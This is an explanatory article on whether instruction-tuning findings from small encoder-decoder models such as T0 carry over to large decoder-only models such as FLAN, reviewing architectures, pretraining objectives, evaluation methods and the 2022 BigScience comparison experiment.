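# Does instruction tuning carry over from small encoder-decoder models to large decoder-only models?

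## What instruction tuning does and how the two architectures differ

Instruction tuning is further training for a large language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers train the model on many different tasks, each written as an instruction in plain language and paired with the answer the model should give. They want the model to also follow instructions for tasks that were not in this training. Some papers call the same procedure multitask prompted finetuning.

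Later work on instruction tuning followed the pattern of two 2021 models, FLAN and T0. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, also called weights). *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, which has 11 billion. FLAN is a decoder-only model, in which a single stack of layers processes the instruction and the answer as one sequence. T0 is an encoder-decoder model, with one stack that processes the input and another that generates the output.

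Much of the early evidence on instruction tuning came from encoder-decoder models no larger than T0. Decoder-only models now dominate, a shift that *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the release of GPT-3 in 2020. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes encoder-decoders as a niche choice for structured transformations where input and output are clearly separate. Whether the early findings hold for the models people now use depends partly on how the two designs differ.

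### From continuing text to answering

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues text. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it may well produce "Give me a recipe for cake", because a list of requests is a plausible document. This example comes from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), which describes instruction tuning as simply estimating p(y | x), the probability of an answer y given an instruction x.

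The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, follows from that description:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the instruction with any input it contains, and yₜ is the t-th token (a word or a piece of one) of the target answer. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.25, that token adds about 1.39 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds about 0.11. The instruction's tokens appear only after the bar, as a condition, so they add nothing to the sum.

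In a decoder-only model, developers use a mask to compute the loss only on the answer. They join the instruction and answer into one sequence, run it through the model, and multiply the loss on every instruction token by zero (*How Far Can Camels Go?*, 2023). Developers still do this. For the direct-answer version of Mellum 2, a decoder-only model, they computed the loss only on the assistant's turns (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). An encoder-decoder needs no mask because the instruction goes into the encoder, which generates no text. Both architectures can therefore train on the same loss, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used the same loss for both when they tuned one family of each kind (*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, 2025).

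The loss is conventionally computed only on the answer tokens, which is perhaps not the best choice. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models from five decoder-only bases of 1 to 8 billion parameters, varying the weight given to instruction and answer tokens. Across 15 pairings of base model and dataset, the conventional loss never had the best average score, and the best weighting beat it by a relative 6.55%. Some of that margin surely comes from selection, because the best of 35 settings in each pairing was picked using the same benchmark scores that were then compared.

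### One entailment question, two routes

In natural language inference, a task that recurs in this literature, the model must judge whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, the encoder-decoder family behind T0, contains a well-known example. The premise is "I hate pigeons," and the hypothesis is "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity." One of T0's templates turns such a pair into a question about whether the hypothesis is also true if the premise is true. The permitted answers are yes, maybe and no, and the right one here is yes.

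Both architectures process the question through attention. Each layer takes a vector xⱼ for every token and computes a new vector yᵢ for each token as a weighted average over the sequence, yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ. A mask forces some of the weights wᵢⱼ to zero, and the two designs differ mainly in their choice of mask.

In the encoder-decoder model, the whole question enters the encoder, which uses bidirectional attention, so each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The vector for "pigeons" in the premise, for example, can draw on "animosity", which comes later. The decoder then produces the answer one token at a time, using two kinds of attention in its layers. Causal self-attention covers the answer tokens written so far. Cross-attention covers the encoder's final vectors, which is how the question influences the answer. For a one-word answer, the decoder relies almost entirely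 on cross-attention because there is no earlier answer text to draw on.

The decoder-only model receives the question and, during training, the answer as one string. Its mask is causal throughout, so wᵢⱼ is zero whenever j is greater than i. The vector for "pigeons" in the premise therefore depends only on the words up to and including "pigeons". The hypothesis tokens can attend to the premise, and the position from which the model predicts "yes" can attend to the whole question, but the premise vectors are still computed without the hypothesis. The T5 paper calls such a representation "unnecessarily limited", which describes the mechanism fairly but leaves open how much the limit reduces accuracy. Current models have the same limit. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that in Gemma 3, a decoder-only model from Google that also takes images, image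 tokens cannot attend to a question that follows the image.

A decoder-only model can also have bidirectional input attention, with no added weights, if researchers lift the causal mask over the input and keep it over the answer. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) call the result a non-causal decoder; an older name is prefix language model. A decoder-only model can also be converted into an encoder-decoder. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) made an encoder from the decoder-only Gemma 2 by switching its self-attention from causal to bidirectional, then made the decoder by adding cross-attention to a second copy. In the later *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) merged the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one operation, much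 like the attention in a decoder-only model, after a test in which the change lowered scores by about 0.3 points on average. The two architectures therefore differ less than their names suggest. The remaining differences are whether input tokens can attend to later input tokens, and whether input and output pass through the same weights.

### What the model practises in pretraining

Architecture rarely varies alone, because each design has a customary pretraining objective.

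Decoder-only models normally use next-token prediction. The model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the probability of the whole text is the product, p(x₁, …, x_T) = Πₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Prefix language modelling uses the same product but starts it at some position k, so everything before k serves only as context. Span corruption, the objective used to train T5, removes some of the words from a text, puts a distinct marker in each gap, and trains the model to output the missing words after the matching markers. For example, it might remove "for inviting" and "last" from the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week."

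These objectives extract very different amounts of training signal from the same text. Wang and colleagues worked with sequences of 626 tokens:

| Objective | Tokens that count towards the loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100% | every token is a target |
| Prefix language modelling | about 50% | the split point is random, and the prefix is context only |
| Span corruption | about 18% | roughly 512 tokens of input yield 114 tokens of target |

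Prefix tokens cannot serve as prediction targets, because bidirectional attention lets each one attend to the token it would have to predict. Each model in that experiment processed 168 billion tokens, so next-token prediction had about 168 billion targets and span corruption about 30 billion. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues accepted a similar disadvantage when they pretrained encoder-decoder models on 1.6 trillion tokens with prefix language modelling, which provided 0.8 trillion targets.

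A low share does not prove that a model is a poor starting point for tuning. A span-corruption target has context on both sides, which is closer to answering a question about a finished passage than to continuing an unfinished one. Confounding is a more serious problem. FLAN began from a decoder-only model trained on next-token prediction, while T0 began from an encoder-decoder trained on a trillion tokens of span corruption and then 100 billion of ordinary language modelling. Any difference between the two systems could come from the architecture, the objective, the size or the tuning data, and comparing the finished systems cannot separate these causes.

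### Why "same size" is ambiguous

Size would seem the easy thing to hold constant. It isn't, because an encoder-decoder spends its parameters differently.

The computation needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it passes through. Suppose one stack of layers has P parameters, the input has n tokens and the output has m. A decoder-only model with one such stack sends every token through it, which takes computation proportional to (n + m) × P. An encoder-decoder model with two such stacks sends the input through the encoder and the output through the decoder, which takes n × P + m × P. The encoder-decoder model therefore has twice the parameters but needs the same amount of computation. T5's developers measured nearly identical times per training step for the two on their hardware.

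Wang and colleagues compared models that needed about the same computation per example. Their decoder-only models had 24 layers and 4.8 billion parameters, and their encoder-decoders had 48 layers and 11 billion. Cross-attention layers account for the parameters beyond an exact doubling. They also raised the encoder-decoders' computation by about 10%, and the encoder-decoders needed about twice the memory. By the same measure, T0, with 11 billion parameters, needed about as much computation per example as a decoder-only model with 5 billion, so comparing it with an 11-billion-parameter decoder-only model would give the decoder more than twice the compute.

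Zhang, Cheng and colleagues call the doubling "arguably unfair" and built pairs with similar parameter counts instead. Their 8-billion-parameter decoder-only model had 32 layers, while its encoder-decoder counterpart had 14 in each stack. The decoder-only model took roughly twice the computation to train. A user short of memory cares about total parameters, while a user paying for processor time cares about computation. A result that favours one architecture when parameters are matched can shrink or vanish when computation is matched, and vice versa.

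Model names also make sizes harder to compare. The Gemma-based encoder-decoder called 9B-9B has 16.7 billion parameters outside its embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors), while the decoder-only Gemma 2 9B has 8.3 billion. Another encoder-decoder, 9B-2B, has 10.4 billion and no obvious decoder-only counterpart. Many current decoder-only models are also hard to compare by size because they are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some of the weights. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) gives the example of a model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active per token. It takes less compute to run than an ordinary 100-billion-parameter model, but it is not equivalent to a 10-billion-parameter one.

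### Measuring what tuning adds

Instruction tuning attracted interest because it was claimed to improve performance on held-out tasks, which researchers keep out of the tuning data and use only for testing. Improvement on kinds of task absent from the tuning data is called cross-task generalisation. How much to hold out is a matter of judgement. Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters and counted a dataset as unseen only if its whole cluster was left out of tuning. To test entailment, they removed the paraphrase datasets as well as the entailment ones, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same is close to deciding whether one follows from the other. The T0 team held out four kinds of task and conceded that the boundaries between tasks are fuzzy. In both studies, the pretraining text may still have contained examples of the held-out tasks.

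Tests also differ in whether the prompt contains solved examples. In zero-shot testing it contains the instruction and no examples. In few-shot testing it contains several, typically 10 to 100 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Few-shot testing does not change the model's weights. Solved examples show the model what form the answer should take. Instruction tuning also teaches this, so the gain from tuning may be larger in zero-shot testing than on the same task with examples in the prompt.

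For questions with fixed options, researchers often score the options instead of having the model generate an answer. They compute the log-likelihood of each option a, which is Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁), and choose the highest. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20, "no" 0.10 and "maybe" 0.05 after the pigeon question, the answer counts as yes, even though 65% of the probability is on other outputs. This method suits base models, which may have the knowledge needed to answer a question but not reliably produce an answer. Longer options tend to score lower because their log-likelihoods sum more negative terms, so many researchers divide by length (the GPT-3 team usually did, but the T0 team did not). Wei and colleagues noticed that the probability of "yes" is split among the many ways of saying it, so they added a list of the allowed answers to the prompt.

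The tuning gain is the score after instruction tuning minus the base model's score on the same test, with the same prompt and scoring method. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for the base model Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, in two common formats. The model scored 50.1% when each answer was scored as a continuation of the question, and 72.4% when the prompt listed the options with letters. Changing the format raised the score by 22 points without any training, which is more than many published gains from tuning. The same change lowered the older GPT-NeoX-20B's score from 38.0% to 26.6%.

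The T0 comparison meets this standard because its baseline is the untuned version of the same model, given the same prompts. The FLAN comparison is looser because the prompts differed. Wei and colleagues gave the tuned model instructions but gave the base model the prompts from the GPT-3 paper, because they judged it unsuited to natural instructions. This probably makes their gain smaller than it would be if both models had received instructions, but it mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of changing the prompt.

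Recent practice often makes a strict comparison harder. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in over 100 languages, scored base models by likelihood and tuned models by the answers they wrote. For closed models there may be no choice. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) had to rely on written answers because the developers do not expose the probabilities. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) found that, among base models, rating answers as continuations works better for small models, while lettered options become more competitive in larger ones. A gain that appears to grow or shrink with model size may therefore be partly due to how the models were tested.

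### Three senses of "carries over"

Whether instruction tuning carries over to large decoder-only models can mean three things, and people who disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions.

In the weakest sense, instruction tuning carries over if it also raises a large decoder-only model's scores on held-out tasks. A developer needs to know whether it does to decide whether to tune at all.

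In a stronger sense, instruction tuning carries over if **the gain stays the same size**. If tuning lifts a small model from 40 to 55 points and a large one from 80 to 84, the gain is still positive but falls from 15 points to 4. It is harder to tell whether tuning has become less effective, because the large model had only 20 points left to gain. Tuning removed nearly the same share of errors from both models, a quarter for the small one and a fifth for the large one. Comparisons of the size of gains should therefore include the base scores.

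The remaining sense is that **the ranking of tuning methods stays the same**. If one mixture of tasks beats another on an 11-billion-parameter encoder-decoder, it should also beat it on a large decoder-only model. Both mixtures could still help but swap places, or they could keep their order while their gains shrink towards zero. This sense matters most to anyone who runs experiments on a small model to save money. Developers already use small proxy models to choose pretraining data, but such choices can be fragile. Qian and colleagues show that two ways of scoring the same six 2-billion-parameter models rank them in largely opposite orders.

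## FLAN and T0 in 2021: opposite results below about 12 billion parameters

Some months before FLAN and T0, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) showed in a much smaller experiment how much the instructions themselves matter. For *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, they collected the guidelines that researchers had written for crowdworkers, who are paid to produce examples for datasets. They split the guidelines of nine datasets into 61 small tasks, such as writing a question about a passage or inventing a plausible wrong answer, and named the collection Natural Instructions. Most tasks came with a definition, some warnings, and both good and bad examples. The team tuned BART-base, a 140-million-parameter encoder-decoder model, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12.

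The version with instructions scored 32 on ROUGE-L, which measures how far the model's text overlaps with a reference answer (100 is a perfect match), while the version without instructions scored 13. Adding more tuning tasks helped the version with instructions but made no clear difference to the other, which is unsurprising because inputs and outputs alone don't show what an unfamiliar task requires. On held-out classification tasks, the version without instructions scored 0. A one-sentence prompt raised that to 7, and adding the definition raised it to 50.

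Mishra and colleagues tuned both versions and compared neither with untuned BART, so the 19-point difference doesn't measure the gain from tuning. Their comparison with GPT-3 also depends on the prompt. BART scored 32 and GPT-3 scored 24 on the same instructions, but when they removed the bad examples from the prompts, GPT-3 rose to 44 and BART only to 35. BART models trained directly on each test task averaged 66, so even the best result on unseen tasks was far below what BART could learn to do.

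### FLAN: better at 68 billion parameters, worse at 8 billion

Wei and colleagues found that instructions still mattered for a model about a thousand times BART's size. When they tuned FLAN on natural instructions, it averaged 55.2 over four held-out clusters of tasks. The average fell to 47.0 at best when they replaced each instruction with the name of the task and dataset, and to 37.3 when they used only inputs and outputs. Training on many tasks without instructions was therefore not enough to match instruction tuning.

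At its full 137 billion parameters, FLAN beat GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 20 of 25 datasets, but its gains over its own base model varied widely. Accuracy rose from 41.8% to 77.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 73.3% to 78.3% on RTE, an entailment test. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage, accuracy fell slightly, from 57.0% to 56.4%. Wei and colleagues suggested that an instruction adds almost nothing to such a task because the model already learned to complete passages in pretraining. Tuning helped on only three of seven datasets that test commonsense reasoning or working out what a pronoun refers to.

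They then repeated the tuning on decoder-only models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. All five had the same tuning data, about 40 tasks from seven clusters. They tested the models on three clusters absent from tuning: entailment, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (factual questions without a source text). The two largest models improved on these held-out tasks, while the three smaller ones got worse.

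Wei and colleagues tested no models between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so the size at which tuning starts to help could lie anywhere in that range. They also used only one set of held-out clusters, and later wrote that they would ideally have averaged over several sets. One of the three clusters was commonsense reasoning, where even the largest model had little to gain. This probably lowered the average gain at every size, but it cannot by itself explain why the gain went from negative to positive as the models got larger.

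The FLAN paper tentatively attributes its result to capacity, roughly the amount that a model's weights can store. Learning 40 tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity and leave it worse at new tasks. A large model could learn the same tasks and still have enough capacity to learn the general skill of following instructions.

### T0: gains from a smaller encoder-decoder

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* introduced T0, a model meant to generalise across tasks without being enormous. Its prompts came from an open call answered by 36 contributors from 24 institutions. When the paper appeared, the resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. T0 was tuned on 39 datasets and tested on four kinds of task that were absent from tuning: entailment, sentence completion, coreference resolution (deciding what a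 pronoun refers to) and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences).

The table gives median accuracy, in per cent, over several prompts. The untuned model is the 11-billion-parameter T5 that was fine-tuned to make the larger T0.

| Test | Chance | Untuned, 11 billion | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 50 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
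| CB (entailment) | 33.3 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| ANLI, round 1 (entailment) | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
| ANLI, round 2 (entailment) | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 (entailment) | 33.3 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 42.4 |
| COPA (completion) | 50 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 90.8 |
| StoryCloze (completion) | 50 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 25 | 27.7 | 27.5 | 33.7 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
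| WSC (coreference) | 50 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| WiC (word sense) | 50 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 |

The 11-billion-parameter model improved on all 11 datasets. It matched or beat GPT-3, which is 16 times larger, on all but Winogrande and HellaSwag. GPT-3's published scores came from a single prompt per dataset, and that choice of prompt probably raised the scores. When the T0 team ran GPT-3 on RTE with ten prompts of their own, the median accuracy across nine of them was about 53%, close to guessing, compared with the published 63.5%.

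T0 also performed comparably to the full-size FLAN, with less than a tenth of the parameters. Averaged over prompts, T0 scored higher than FLAN on CB (70.1% to 64.1%) and RTE (80.8% to 78.3%), but lower on Winogrande (59.9% to 67.3%) and ANLI.

The evidence at 3 billion parameters is weaker. The T0 team wrote that tuning improves models at least as small as that, but their full results give no scores for an untuned 3-billion-parameter model. The untuned 11-billion-parameter model was near chance on most of the tests, and a smaller one probably would have been too. If so, tuning clearly helped the smaller T0 on RTE, CB, COPA and StoryCloze, and perhaps on WSC. On the other six datasets, the smaller T0 scored within three points of chance and so showed little sign of improvement.

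Starting near chance also matters for the conflict with FLAN, because a model that is already guessing cannot get much worse. The untuned T5 was a weak zero-shot model for its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 10.7% with GPT-3's prompt format and version of the data. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 72.5%, though the T0 team suspected that it had an advantage from having trained on much of the test text. FLAN's untuned 8-billion-parameter model evidently had some zero-shot ability, since tuning lowered its score. Tuning could therefore have damaged both models, with the damage visible only in FLAN's because it began with useful zero-shot ability.

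### Did 40 tasks fill the small models?

T0 is a problem for the capacity explanation because it was trained on 39 datasets, nearly as many as the roughly 40 used for the FLAN models in the size experiment. If that many datasets use up the capacity of a decoder-only model with 8 billion parameters, they should also use up the capacity of an encoder-decoder model with 3 billion. Yet the 3-billion-parameter T0 did well on several held-out tests. Extra computation does not obviously explain this either, since even the larger T0 needs less computation per example than FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model.

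BART, which has a third of the parameters of the smallest FLAN model, got better at unseen tasks as Mishra and colleagues added training tasks with instructions. If capacity were the constraint, adding tasks should have made it worse. Results for the larger T0 were mixed. When the T0 team expanded its tuning data from 39 datasets to 49, the median score fell on three of the five entailment tests, including a drop from 81.2% to 65.0% on RTE. With 55 datasets, the median was higher than with 39 on all five tests.

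*The Flan Collection* (2023) describes tuning T5 models of five sizes on 8 to more than 1,800 tasks and testing them on MMLU, a held-out multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Only the smallest model, T5-Small, peaked before the full set of tasks. T5-Base was still improving, even though it has fewer parameters (roughly 250 million) than the smallest FLAN model and was tuned on more than 40 times as many tasks.

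This evidence, all from encoder-decoders, rules out the simple version of the capacity explanation, in which a few billion parameters are too few to hold 40 tasks. But a small decoder-only model might use its parameters less efficiently during tuning, or tuning might overwrite abilities it acquired in pretraining, even if it had capacity to spare. One way to check would have been to tune the 8-billion-parameter FLAN model on, say, five tasks, which should have hurt it less than 40 if capacity was the problem. Wei and colleagues did not report such a run.

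### Span corruption and more varied prompts

The T0 team called the conflict surprising and proposed two explanations. One was that T0 came from an encoder-decoder model pretrained on span corruption, which they described as far more effective than pretraining on ordinary language modelling. The other was that their prompts were longer and more inventive than FLAN's.

Wang and colleagues point out that researchers had shown span corruption's advantage in transfer learning, where a model is trained and tested on the same task. A better starting point for learning a task from thousands of examples may not be better for a task with no examples. The explanation also doesn't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining objective. BART fits the pattern because it is also an encoder-decoder that learned to repair damaged text, but Mishra and colleagues didn't tune a decoder-only model for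 comparison.

Wei and colleagues mention that another group had also reported improvements after tuning GPT-2 Large, a decoder-only model with 770 million parameters, to learn from solved examples in the prompt. This is a possible counterexample, because it suggests that next-token prediction does not always prevent a model that small from benefiting from training on many tasks. But the setting was few-shot, and the losses in FLAN's small models were zero-shot, so both results can be right.

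FLAN and T0 did use different kinds of prompts. A typical FLAN template for entailment gives the two sentences and asks, "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" One of T0's prompts for spotting duplicate questions says the user is an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether two posts can be merged. Wei and colleagues tried 1, 4 and 10 templates per dataset for FLAN and found almost no effect on held-out tasks, while more prompts did help T0. The T0 team thought the variety of its prompts might also explain this disagreement.

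But T0's own results suggest that variety within each dataset was not the main cause of its gains. The T0 team tuned more copies of the 11-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps with fewer prompts. Each average below is the mean of their published medians over the 11 datasets in the table above.

| Average number of tuning prompts per dataset | Mean of the medians |
|---|---|
| 0 (untuned) | 43.2 |
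| 1 | 57.3 |
| 5.7 | 60.0 |
| 8.03 (T0) | 62.5 |

A single prompt per dataset yielded 14 of the 19 points. The small FLAN models had up to ten templates for every dataset and still got worse, so a shortage of templates is probably not why. The style of the prompts may still matter more than their number. Even with one prompt each, T0's 39 datasets had prompts by many different people, whereas FLAN's templates may all have sounded alike. Both teams ran their prompt experiments on models that already gained from tuning, so neither result shows whether prompts in a more varied style would have made tuning improve an 8-billion-parameter decoder-only model.

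### What else differed

The two teams used different architectures, pretraining and prompts, and they also made different choices at nearly every step of tuning and testing. BigScience, the open research project that produced T0, lists several of its settings in the description published with the model.

| | FLAN, all five sizes | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.001 |
| Dropout during tuning | no rate given | 0.1 |
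| Tuning steps | 30,000 | 12,200 |
| Tokens per step | 8,192 | about 1.05 million of input |
| Version tested | the last one | the best on validation data for the tuning tasks |
| Prompts for the untuned model | GPT-3's | the same as for the tuned model |

T0's learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, was about 33 times FLAN's. That ratio is hard to interpret, because a suitable rate depends on the model, and T0's rate of 0.001 was standard for T5. It may matter more that Wei and colleagues used one rate for models ranging from 422 million to 137 billion parameters, since a rate that works for the largest could easily be a poor one for the smallest.

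Dropout switches off a random share of the network's internal signals during training, which makes a model less likely to memorise its training examples. T0 was trained with it at the usual rate for T5. If FLAN's small models had none, they might have fitted the tuning tasks too closely and lost some ability on others. Testing only the last version of each model would then have hurt FLAN's results further, whereas the T0 team could choose an earlier version. But they made that choice using only tasks from the tuning data, so they might have missed a decline on held-out tasks.

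The test prompts may explain much of the disagreement. FLAN's tuned model got instructions, but its untuned model did not and could hardly have used them. When asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, the untuned model continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Yet even T0, which was tuned, did better on HellaSwag when the T0 team removed the instructions from the prompts, with median accuracy rising from 33.7% to 57.9%. The same change made little difference on Winogrande. HellaSwag was one of the held-out tests in FLAN's size experiment, so some of the apparent harm to small models could come from the prompts.

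T0's tuning data was probably also closer to its tests. Wei and colleagues left the paraphrase datasets out of the size experiment. They also left out Cosmos QA, a reading test that requires common sense, because it was too close to the commonsense tests. T0 trained on Cosmos QA and the paraphrase datasets. The T0 team defended using the paraphrase data because one of them had read through ANLI and RTE and found almost no entailed pairs that were also paraphrases, and because in earlier research, training on paraphrases first had lowered scores on RTE. That defence is reasonable for entailment, but it does not cover sentence completion, where practice on multiple-choice questions about everyday situations could well have helped with COPA and StoryCloze, two of T0's largest gains.

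Neither team discussed the largest numerical difference between FLAN and T0, which is the number of tokens used for tuning. FLAN's 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens come to about 0.25 billion tokens. T0's 12,200 steps, each with 1,024 sequences of up to 1,024 input tokens, come to about 12.8 billion, or roughly 50 times as many. Wang and colleagues used a similar amount, 13 billion tokens, when they later tuned their own models on T0's data. These totals for FLAN and T0 are calculated from published settings, and the two teams may have counted tokens slightly differently, but no plausible difference in counting would explain a 50-fold difference.

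FLAN's small models could have been tuned too briefly, so that they learned the answer formats of the 40 tuning tasks but not how to follow instructions in general. The larger models improved with the same 0.25 billion tokens, so tuning length could explain the conflicting results only if small models need more practice than large ones. T0 had far more tuning and still improved, which fits less well with the opposite explanation, that tuning erodes what a model learned in pretraining. Deciding between these explanations would require tuning a decoder-only model of about 8 billion parameters for as long as T0 was tuned. Wang and colleagues came close in 2022, with decoder-only models of 4.8 billion parameters and an experiment that varied architecture and pretraining objective separately.

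## The 2022 experiment that varied architecture and pretraining objective separately

BigScience had to choose an architecture and a pretraining objective for BLOOM, its planned 176-billion-parameter model, so it had a practical reason to find out why the FLAN and T0 results disagreed. Wang and colleagues therefore pretrained a set of smaller models from scratch, varied the two choices separately, and tuned every model on T0's data.

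### Six models on about the same budget

The study compared three architectures: the causal decoder, which is the ordinary decoder-only model; the non-causal decoder, which has bidirectional attention over the input; and the encoder-decoder. Wang and colleagues pretrained one copy of each architecture on span corruption and another on language modelling, for six models in total. Language modelling meant next-token prediction for the causal decoder and prefix language modelling for the other two.

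Every model trained on 168 billion tokens of C4, the web text Google collected for T5. Tuning then used 13 billion tokens from the same 39 datasets as T0, with the same prompts, learning rate and dropout.

The team skipped the ordinary language modelling that T0's recipe includes between span corruption and tuning. They had tried a short version of this step, with 4 billion tokens, on early models pretrained on 42 billion tokens. Across three architectures and two test suites, it raised the score after tuning in three of the six cases and lowered it in the other three, never by more than 1.1 points.

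One of the suites, T0-Eval, has the 11 datasets from the T0 paper. Its score is each dataset's median accuracy over several prompts, averaged across the datasets. The other, EAI-Eval, comes from the testing software of EleutherAI, an open research group. It has 31 datasets, each with one prompt styled after those in the GPT-3 paper. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, before and after tuning.

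| Architecture | Pretraining objective | T0-Eval before | T0-Eval after | EAI-Eval before | EAI-Eval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | next-token prediction | 42.4 | 51.4 | 44.2 | 50.4 |
| Causal decoder | span corruption | – | 50.3 | – | 47.1 |
| Non-causal decoder | prefix language modelling | 41.8 | 54.0 | 43.5 | 48.9 |
| Non-causal decoder | span corruption | – | 55.2 | – | 51.0 |
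| Encoder-decoder | prefix language modelling | 41.7 | 45.8 | 39.9 | 44.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | span corruption | – | 60.6 | – | 51.3 |
| Random guessing | | 41.7 | | 32.9 | |

The dashes mark results that are missing because Wang and colleagues did not test the fully pretrained span-corruption models before tuning. Halfway through pretraining, those models still scored close to chance.

### A decoder with 4.8 billion parameters improved

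The causal decoder pretrained on next-token prediction is the nearest equivalent to FLAN's smaller models. Tuning improved it by 9.0 points on T0-Eval and 6.2 on EAI-Eval. It has 4.8 billion parameters, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter FLAN model that tuning made worse. A decoder of that size can therefore benefit from instruction tuning, even if it was pretrained only on next-token prediction.

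The gain on T0-Eval is larger but is weaker evidence, because the untuned score of 42.4 was less than a point above guessing and tuning could hardly have lowered it. On EAI-Eval, the untuned decoder scored 11 points above guessing, so tuning could have lowered its score, but the score rose. Three of the EAI-Eval datasets (two paraphrase tests and a set of science questions) were also in the tuning data, but they can't account for the whole gain, because their scores would have had to rise by an average of 64 points.

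EAI-Eval is an imperfect test of cross-task generalisation because many of its datasets are multiple-choice questions, which are also common in T0's tuning data. Some of the gain therefore came on new datasets of a familiar kind. T0-Eval holds out whole kinds of task, but an untuned model has almost no room to get worse on it. Together, the results on the two suites make it unlikely that tuning damaged this decoder overall.

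The same project later found gains in a much smaller decoder. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) reports that even a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters improved on held-out tasks after tuning on a multilingual extension of T0's data.

It is still unclear what went wrong with FLAN's small models. Wang and colleagues used dropout, T0's more varied prompts, and about 50 times as many tuning tokens as the FLAN team. They also gave the untuned and tuned models identical test prompts. One or more of these differences could be responsible, but they tested only dropout separately.

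### Tuning without dropout

Wang and colleagues pretrained without dropout and tuned with a dropout rate of 0.1, as the T0 team had. When they repeated the tuning without dropout, T0-Eval scores were clearly lower. They published this comparison only as a chart, and described the effect as proportionally similar for every architecture and objective.

Leaving out dropout hurt all the models by a similar proportion, so it can't explain why one pairing of architecture and objective beat another. It might explain part of the trouble with FLAN, because Wei and colleagues gave no dropout rate. But FLAN's large models improved while its small ones got worse, so missing dropout would have to hurt small models more. The 2022 experiment can't test this because it used only one size per architecture.

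Dropout may help in tuning because models overfit more easily there than in pretraining. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, found that models did better without dropout when they went through their pretraining text only once, a setting in which they barely overfit. Thirty-nine datasets in a limited number of templates are probably much easier to memorise than a large sample of the web. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also treated the two stages differently, using no dropout in pretraining and a rate of 0.05 in tuning.

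### The encoder-decoder won only with span corruption

The T0 team had suggested that span corruption was responsible for T0's success. Wang and colleagues found that, after tuning, the encoder-decoder scored 14.8 points higher on T0-Eval and 7.1 higher on EAI-Eval if it had been pretrained with span corruption instead of prefix language modelling. The non-causal decoder scored only 1.2 and 2.1 points higher with span corruption, and the causal decoder scored 1.1 and 3.3 points lower, so span corruption is evidently not a better preparation for tuning in general.

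The encoder-decoder architecture did not help by itself either. When pretrained with prefix language modelling, it scored lowest of the six architecture-objective pairs on both suites after tuning, behind decoders with less than half its parameters. Doubling its pretraining from 84 to 168 billion tokens slightly lowered its T0-Eval score after tuning, from 46.5 to 45.8, while the other five pairs improved.

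The number of prediction targets can't explain this, because span corruption provides far fewer of them. In the blog post *What happened to BERT & T5?*, former Google researcher Yi Tay calls the low share of tokens that count towards the loss a big drawback of span corruption when models have equal compute. Yet the best model after tuning in this experiment had learned from little more than a third as many targets as the worst.

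One plausible reason is that a decoder trained to continue long passages may learn to make little use of the encoder, because it can predict most tokens from the ones just before them. A decoder trained to fill gaps that average three tokens has to rely on the encoder, because the words it has already written are of little help. Answering a question about a given text is more like filling gaps. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

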